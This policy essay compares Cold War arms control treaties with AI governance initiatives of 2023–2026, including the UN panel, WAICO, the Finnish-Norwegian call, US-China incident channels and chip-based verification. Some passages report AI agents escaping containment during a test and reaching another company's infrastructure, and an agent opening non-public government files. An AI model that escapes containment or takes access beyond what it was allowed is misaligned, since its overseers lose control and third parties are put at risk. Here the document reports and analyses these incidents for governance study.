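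The best evidence in these cases that rivalry matters comes from early gun controls in England and Japan. In 1523 Henry VIII restricted gun ownership in England to the rich, but he dropped the restriction in 1543 when he went to war with France. Japan's Tokugawa government took control of gun-making in 1607 and let it dwindle for about 250 years, during which it faced no serious enemy abroad until American warships arrived in 1853. Both were domestic rules, so they are weak evidence about bargaining between states, but they suggest that a government quickly abandons restraint once it has a rival to fight.

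In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) list 42 arms control treaties since 1868 to check for precedents. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The paper mainly classifies ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and at what stage.

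They explain the obvious counterexamples. Nuclear weapons were a better substitute for biological ones, and British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The space treaty was less risky because it limited deployment but not development, and a state can answer a rival's deployment faster than it can restart a research programme. The ABM Treaty limited a system that would have cost a great deal without changing the balance of power.

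Other cases also fit. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing, and other missiles could reach the targets of those banned in 1987. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 would come closer to a counterexample, since it restricts the development of nuclear weapons themselves, but it has never entered into force. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is a stronger candidate because it limited battleships, by which governments then measured naval power. It fixed tonnage for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. Such limits lasted about 14 years, until Japan, which resented its share, let them expire. But the treaty limited numbers and size more than development, and it left out cruisers and submarines, which the navies could build instead.

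The claim holds, partly because it excludes so much. A state that gives up a weapon must believe it can manage without it, so almost any successful ban will appear afterwards to have had a substitute. The ABM Treaty did, however, prohibit both sides from developing or testing some kinds of missile defence. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also go too far when they write that their list contains no precedent for verified limits on the major powers, since it includes the 1987 missile treaty, which they record as having inspections. The narrower claim, that there is no known case of rivals giving up something they both thought decisive, is still a fair warning.

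They find a strong precedent only for non-proliferation combined with norms among the states that already have the technology. One reason is that the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first, so a major power loses less if a state cheats. This agrees with the table, where the superpowers accepted real inspections only in other countries.

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements in depth: the IAEA, the START treaties that reduced American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their controls on arms exports. For each, they described its purpose, powers and governance, and a case of non-compliance. They concluded that verification is essential, mainly by contrasting the biological treaty, which has no inspectors, with the two agencies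 that do.

Yet they found non-compliance in all five regimes. In Iran, an opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the inspectors followed. So inspectors help most when someone can tell them where to look. The sample includes only regimes that were founded, so it cannot show what founding one takes. The Outer Space Treaty would probably not exist if its founders had treated verification as essential. No state has openly broken its ban on orbital nuclear weapons.

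### What the lists leave out

Governments and historians keep good records of treaties, but a proposal that never leaves the ministry where it was written may survive only as a single memorandum. Gerard Smith's 1969 plan for a freeze never reached the Soviet delegation, and it appears in neither of the long lists.

This can distort a comparison between early and late attempts. As an invented example, suppose governments make 20 early attempts, of which 5 succeed, and 20 late ones, of which 10 succeed. Early failures often happen before formal talks begin, so historians might record only 3 of the 15. Late failures are more public, so historians might record 5 of the 10. The record would contain 5 successes in 8 early attempts (63 per cent) and 10 in 15 late ones (67 per cent). Waiting would have doubled the chance of success, but the record would show almost no difference. The bias could also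 run the other way if historians write more about failed visionary schemes, such as the Baruch Plan, than about dull failures in committee.

The cases also influenced one another. The space treaty borrowed from the Antarctic one, for example, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues note that the chemical inspectorate was also modeled on the IAEA. Scharre and Lamberth think that each successful Cold War agreement made the next more likely. The ten rows therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent trials would. Washington and Moscow also dominate nearly all the cases, so the table may describe their habits as much as those of great powers in general.

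The most serious problem is that timing is correlated with military value and ease of verification. The early bans that succeeded covered weapons of low military value, and several of the late agreements had better means of verification. Comparing pairs of cases that differ in only one or two respects is more useful for separating these influences than adding more treaties to the list. ABM systems and MIRVs are one such pair, and their different outcomes suggest that military value mattered, and possibly verification too.

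### Thaws and scares

Another comparison concerns the effect of tension. The Soviet Union refused a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit during the Cuban missile crisis and accepted one within a year. The fear the crisis caused and the easing of tension afterward are the more likely reasons for the change, though better spy satellites may also have helped.

The treaty dates show a similar pattern. The counts below use the list by Emery-Xu and colleagues, add two treaties it omits (the 1963 test ban and the 1977 ban on environmental warfare), and treat three protocols on conventional weapons as one agreement. The list covers only arms treaties, so it leaves out the IAEA.

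| Period | Treaties | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959–1966 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1967–1972 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 1973–1984 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1985–1991 | 5 | 0.7 |

Choosing the periods after seeing the dates, as this section does, makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Two of the treaties created regional nuclear-free zones, in Latin America and the South Pacific, and had little to do with superpower bargaining, but removing them leaves the same peaks. The list has ten more treaties from 1992 to 1997, when the rivalry was over, but only six from the next twenty years. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the bodies before it had produced a major agreement every few years, but by 2024 the Conference had produced none for more than a quarter of a century.

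The rivals signed none of the regimes in the comparative table at the height of a crisis. That supports Jervis, who thought security regimes needed some confidence in the other side's intentions. Scharre and Lamberth add a related point, that states need arms control most when they are least able to trust each other. But people call a period a thaw partly because governments signed agreements during it, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, finished in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, shows that rivals can still agree in tense periods to limit weapons they hardly need.

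A crisis is a less reliable cause of agreement than an easing of tensions. No large shock prompted the Antarctic, ABM and biological weapons treaties, and the greatest shock of the period, the atomic bombing of two cities, led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that a spectacularly disruptive technology, or a sense of crisis in world politics, can turn radical proposals into official policy. That happened in Washington in 1946, but Moscow did not want the same policy. The missile crisis had more effect because it frightened both governments at once, and neither had to give up a lead to respond.

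Even after a crisis, the speed of the response depended on how much work negotiators had already done. The superpowers signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis because they had already negotiated for years and could settle for a more limited ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they still had to draft, opened for signature almost six years after the crisis.

Inspections that rivals accept during a thaw may end when the thaw does. The first START treaty, signed in July 1991, let American and Russian inspectors stay permanently at certain sites in each other's countries. Its 2010 successor dropped this arrangement and relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues tentatively attribute the change to cost and greater trust. Russia stopped the visits in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended the treaty the following February. Both countries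 said they would stay within the warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

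## Artificial intelligence since 2023

In November 2023 the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, in England, that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to little beyond further meetings. Since then, governments have created two UN bodies and a Chinese-led organisation, and the United States and China have agreed to hold talks and open a channel for serious incidents. None of these arrangements lets inspectors into a developer's premises.

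### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The agreement at Bletchley proved hard to repeat. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. That August the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither body covers military AI. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding rules.

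The UN's work on AI has begun with less great-power support than its work on atomic energy did. Washington and Moscow both supported the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, when its task was only to study the problem. The AI panel is also a study group, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) built by OpenAI escaped their containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the panel treated the escape as an unusually clear warning of how people could lose control of AI systems. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also opened non-public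 files on a government health statistics site, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data.

### An organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. By November it had 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names 37 of them: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Russia, Iran, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but not India or any member of NATO or the European Union.

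WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Magliveras lists its functions, which include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building skills, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. This resembles the nuclear clearing house that the Americans proposed in 1954. But the United States attached inspections to the IAEA's help, and WAICO's listed functions do not include inspection.

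The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China was the first, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later in November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. Only China and Russia are known to have approved the agreement, so 26 November is probably just the date of the decree.

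Magliveras worries about the low threshold. WAICO's council can meet when two-thirds of the members attend, and if it cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With all 38 members, a meeting needs 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 can decide. With three members, two could meet, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. China, Russia and one other state could therefore adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had joined, and lock-in would then favour those three.

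WAICO's founders have gone ahead with willing states and left membership open to others, much as the Americans did when they drew Moscow into the atomic talks in 1955. But the Soviet Union risked exclusion from an industry that its rival was about to spread around the world, whereas the United States has many of the leading AI companies and its own international group. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) reports that 25 states have signed Pax Silica, the State Department's declaration on AI and supply-chain security, and that Kazakhstan is the only signatory that also belongs to WAICO.

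### A call for an institution that could verify

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway made the most ambitious official proposal on 21 September 2026. Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

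Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the call at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Neither did Russia, so the call had no signatory from the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Three of the 20 countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also belong to WAICO, which suggests that some governments will join any initiative that offers them a say. According to Regroup Playbook, a policy newsletter, more than 30 countries backed the call by the autumn.

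Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that settles principles and procedures first and leaves firm limits to later protocols. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support, and they want the General Assembly to start negotiations.

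In earlier environmental treaties, governments signed a general convention first and negotiated limits later, with mixed results. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 on the ozone layer contained no limits on the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol added them two and a half years later, after scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica and while manufacturers were developing substitutes. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. Both conventions gave negotiators a forum, but the limits depended on how much the strongest states had to give up.

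In late November António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the Global Dialogue meets again in May 2027. Fearon's work suggests that a deadline speeds up bargaining if both sides believe the opportunity will disappear, but governments face no consequences for missing this one.

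### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what Trump calls super intelligence, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

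The superpowers had the same problem with their hotline, a teletype link they agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they added a list of events that called for immediate contact, including an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion and signs of interference with their warning systems. A comparable list for AI might include an agent breaking into the other country's networks, or the theft of a dangerous model. Negotiators could write it without agreeing to any inspections.

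A list would not guarantee that anyone answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Unlike the incidents the hotline was meant for, an AI incident is likely to begin inside a private company, and its government can pass on only what the company has noticed and reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

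The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither army is likely to want software starting a war by itself, so the pledge requires them to give up little. Bessent's wording would also allow a commander to launch a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets. Nobody has proposed a way to check compliance, and in this respect the pledge resembles the ban on orbital bombs.

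Meanwhile the United States is trying to widen its lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which The Straits Times describes as Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

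| Arrangement | Date | United States | China | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Created August 2025 | Voted against its members | Voted for them | None |
| WAICO | Signed July 2026 | Outside | Host and first to ratify | None listed |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | September 2026 | Not signed at launch | Not signed at launch | Proposed for a future institution |
| Dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Party | Party | None |
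| Pledge on military decisions | November 2026 | Party | Party | None |

The United States and China have joined the same AI agreements only when the terms required very little of them. Many Cold War agreements, including the IAEA's statute, also required little at first, so this does not rule out stronger commitments later.

### Is it still early?

The chance to found a regime "early" in the first sense, before the rivalry hardened, has probably passed. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and each government treats the other's progress in AI as a threat. But relations between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are fairly warm. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts three meetings in 2026 and expects a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.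 The Cold War rivals signed most of their agreements when relations were warmer, so a government that wants a deal has some reason to hurry, though relations may stay warm after the truce ends.

The second meaning concerns the maturity of the technology. Millions of people already use AI at work, and companies have built products and data centres around it, so a general ban would do far more economic damage now than in 2020. Systems that act for long periods without supervision are newer, and the rules for them are still unsettled. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was similarly late for the bomb but early for civil nuclear power. Rules for autonomous agents could still come early in this sense, although rules for chatbots no longer can.

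It is hardest to be early in the third sense, before a capability has spread, because the leading models seem to be only months ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the leaders. The two estimates are not fully consistent, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and both rely mainly on standard tests, for which developers can prepare their models.

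The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect 43 months after Eisenhower proposed the agency, about six times the average Chinese lag in AI. If a treaty restricting one particular AI capability took that long, the countries that were behind would probably have the capability long before the treaty took effect. An agreement would have to include a procedure for dealing with new capabilities, or be negotiated as fast as the Outer Space Treaty, which took seven months from the first drafts to signature.

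One advantage of the small gap between the United States and China in AI is that American leaders cannot count on a long monopoly. Both failures in the comparison of cases came when a single state had the weapon, and the superpowers agreed more easily once each had something to lose. American leaders may still expect a long monopoly, as General Groves did in the 1940s. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He may well be right, but a long lead in chips has not so far produced a long lead in models.

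### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan to draw lessons for AI, and they list several ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. AI is also widely used in civilian life, and limits on it may be harder to verify. Its strategic value may keep growing, while a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads.

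Private ownership matters less than it may seem, because governments can still give companies orders. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. The episode suggests a determined government can stop a private developer quickly, though clumsily. But private developers have lobbyists and shareholders, which the wartime bomb project lacked, so a government may be less willing to stop them.

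Several of the companies' leaders have asked for international rules. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". Regroup Playbook records that Anthropic's Dario Amodei later backed a global standards body and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared standards. Their support is useful to advocates of regulation, but they have an interest in the outcome, because they would help to write the standards and their firms could meet the costs more easily than smaller competitors could.

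Because AI is widely used, broad limits on it would be disruptive, much as a ban on motor vehicles would have been in the 1920s. The usual proposal is to regulate only the most capable systems. In a November 2026 paper, Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, proposes a narrower approach that imposes extra duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and others are foreseeably exposed to it. Developers would notify a regulator in confidence but would not need a licence. This would spare most users, but it would still be hard to separate helpful from harmful uses of the same model, because the ability to find flaws in a program helps both people who repair it and people who break into it.

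The absence of a plateau may be the most important difference. In the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so each could afford to share an interest in stopping other countries. In AI, a leader may expect next year's advantage to be worth more than this year's. Fearon's formula for what a state wins by holding out, (*x* − *y*)/*d*, assumes that its yearly advantage stays constant. If the advantage grows by a share *g* each year, and *g* is less than the discount rate *d*, the prize becomes

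(*x* − *y*) / (*d* − *g*)

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a constant advantage of 1 a year has a present value of 10. If the advantage grows by 5 per cent a year, that value rises to 20, and at 8 per cent it rises to 50. A state that expects its lead to compound therefore has much more reason to hold out for its own terms.

Advocates reply that the two countries may come to fear AI itself more than each other. A system that escaped control would threaten both, and neither would gain from having built it. The argument is serious, and Xi's language in Shenzhen leans towards it. The missile crisis had a similar effect because it frightened both governments in the same fortnight. The incidents of 2026 have so far frightened mainly smaller countries and people inside the industry, although the September channel shows that Washington and Beijing also took some notice.

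### Counting chips

Regroup Playbook argues that nuclear-style verification of AI is nearly impossible, because anyone can copy and modify software across borders. This is true of a finished model but less true of training one, since a frontier model requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the best ones. The data centres that house these chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. This is why several of the writers in Hatz's 2025 review compare chips to enriched uranium.

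The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit explained how this could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the records from a sample of chips matched a run the developer had declared. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

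Sampling can be surprisingly effective. Suppose that a country has declared 1 million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of those 10,000 is approximately

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips this comes to 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that every chip has been declared. Inspectors could examine every declared chip and still miss a hidden stock, just as inspectors who counted declared uranium in Iraq missed the secret programme.

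The computing needed for a given ability also falls over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better methods had halved it about every eight months. At that rate, the forbidden run would need only 1,250 chips after two years, and inspectors would have to sample about 2,400 to keep the 95 per cent chance. The IAEA does not face this problem, because physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires. A rule covering every system above a certain danger level would become harder to enforce each year. Limiting the rule to the largest runs would keep it easier to check, but it would miss more of the dangerous systems.

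Chip inspections also raise the exposure problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A data centre may hold commercial secrets and military work as well as the training run being inspected, so neither government will readily let its rival's experts inside. Shavit tried to design a check that would not reveal the model, but both sides would have to trust the equipment that performed it. Nobody has yet tried such a system between hostile states.

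American export policy may weaken this form of verification in the long run. While China depends on foreign chips, outsiders can estimate how many it has. If the restrictions help persuade China to make its own chips, as its small orders for the H200 suggest, only China will know the number. The chip bottleneck is therefore a window in the strict sense, though nobody knows how long it will last. Chinese leaders may also see little reason to accept inspections based on a bottleneck that Washington is using to hold China back.

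Even successful inspections would mainly help before a model was released. Once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, have left the developer's control, they cannot be recalled, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. A verification body for AI would therefore need to act earlier in the process than the IAEA does, because stolen weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied.

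### The example of civil aviation

Some writers think aviation is a better model for governing AI than nuclear technology. Late in 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to settle the rules for international flights. The United States made most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted "freedom in the air", while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never settled this dispute and left landing rights largely to deals between pairs of countries. They agreed much more readily on safety, because everyone benefits from reliable weather reports and competent pilots.

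The resulting International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began work in April 1947. It sets standards, now in 19 technical annexes, and national regulators enforce them. Regroup Playbook recommends the same division for AI, in which one body would handle common safety rules and smaller groups would handle disputes about chips and exports. It also praises aviation's handling of accidents. Pilots and airlines report mistakes without fear that courts will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence. AI developers might be more open about near misses on similar terms.

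The Chicago conference is weak evidence about great-power rivalry, though. The Soviet Union withdrew shortly before it opened, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and did not join the organisation until 1970. The quarrel in Chicago was between allies. The convention also excludes military aircraft, as WAICO's founding agreement excludes military AI. The conference was not early either, since the Wright brothers had flown 41 years before and the powers had already written an aviation treaty in 1919.

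The Soviet absence did little damage. Western airlines did not need Soviet cooperation to fly safely between New York and London, and the superpowers arranged a route between New York and Moscow themselves, with the first regular flights in 1968. Soviet membership became useful later. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The next year ICAO's members, including the Soviet Union, agreed on an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, though it took 14 years to enter into force.

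A body that limited dangerous AI could not ignore a great power's absence as easily as an aviation body could. An unsafe airline mostly endangers its own passengers and people on the ground, whereas a model released in one country can be used to attack computers in any other. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for shared tests and incident reports, which are worth having even if a rival stays out, but a much weaker one for limits that each side would keep only if the other did.

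Aviation does offer one idea for enforcement. Countries recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet minimum standards, and can keep out those that don't. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard, and members would refuse imports from uncertified countries. The countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call could start such a scheme without American or Chinese permission, because developers want to sell to them. They would first have to decide whether to accept each other's evaluations, which Biometric Update identifies as an open question for Singapore's proposed convention. They would also risk losing access to the best models.

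### Start a body, open a channel or wait

Stubb, Støre, Balakrishnan and Guterres all want governments to begin building institutions now, and Altman has argued the same, citing the IAEA as an example. None of them expects a complete inspectorate at once. The IAEA's history partly supports them, but the biological weapons treaty shows that a weak agreement can stay weak.

A new body would be more likely to grow if its founders gave it a permanent staff and a clause that let states volunteer for more inspection later, as Thailand's amendment did in 1956. WAICO will have a council, a secretariat and the power to create subsidiary bodies, so it could grow. But its members are mostly buyers of AI, and it is more likely to become a source of technical aid and standards than an inspectorate for Chinese laboratories. The institution proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian call would have more suitable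 powers, but it does not yet exist, and neither of the main AI powers had endorsed it when the call was launched.

Two competing clubs would also be worse for AI than for some other technologies. The Western and Soviet satellite organisations could each carry telephone calls without the other, but an American club and a Chinese club could not verify each other, even if both had excellent inspectors for their own members. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He may have calculated that the UN could eventually unite the clubs if it stayed on good terms with both.

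Bessent has focused mostly on the narrow alternative, a direct channel between Washington and Beijing. It needs no treaty or inspectors, and it deals with the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. The hotline began the same way, and the superpowers later added the list of occasions in 1971 and rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. Such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and other countries get no say in it, though an incident may well begin or end on their networks, as Australia's did.

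The two approaches are compatible. The superpowers agreed on the hotline in the same summer that Moscow began to support IAEA safeguards. The greater risk is that leaders announce a channel, treat the matter as settled and never decide what it is for. The first sign would be another summit that ends without a list of incidents for the channel to cover.

Some preparation requires no agreement between the rivals. Balakrishnan wants to start with scientific cooperation on comparable tests, because countries don't trust one another enough for more. Nearly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the American government to support work on the technical and governance tools needed to slow development deliberately. Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. In 1976, a group of scientific experts in Geneva began to work out how seismic stations could detect explosions,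 and negotiators could build on the group's network when they wrote the comprehensive test ban twenty years later.

The Trump administration rejects a global regulator. It argues that American companies lead in AI, that rules would slow them down, and that their lead protects the country better than a treaty would. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so governments that see him as the main obstacle could wait about two years for his successor. New leaders have sometimes made agreement possible, but Stalin's successors took more than two years to join the atomic talks, and an American president of either party might be just as unwilling to give up a lead.

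Russia's objections are different and centre on military AI. Russia has joined WAICO and says it wants the UN to be the central forum, but in December 2024 Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Russian diplomats want to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Russia can therefore support new organisations for civilian AI at little risk, as long as they do not cover its armed forces.

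Some academics doubt that restricting AI is the right aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, like electricity, and that governments should make institutions resilient to misuse. They think attempts to stop its spread would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. Röhrlich's warning about flattering histories of the IAEA supports their doubts, as does the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that major powers have not given up a decisive military technology that had no substitute.

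Their case for resilience is strong for harms that arrive gradually and leave time to respond. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into other organisations' systems before its developer has released it, as happened in July. Better defences would help against such an agent too, and a country can build them without its rival's agreement. But a company testing a dangerous system can still put people at risk in other countries who never agreed to the test, and their governments currently have no right to know about it.
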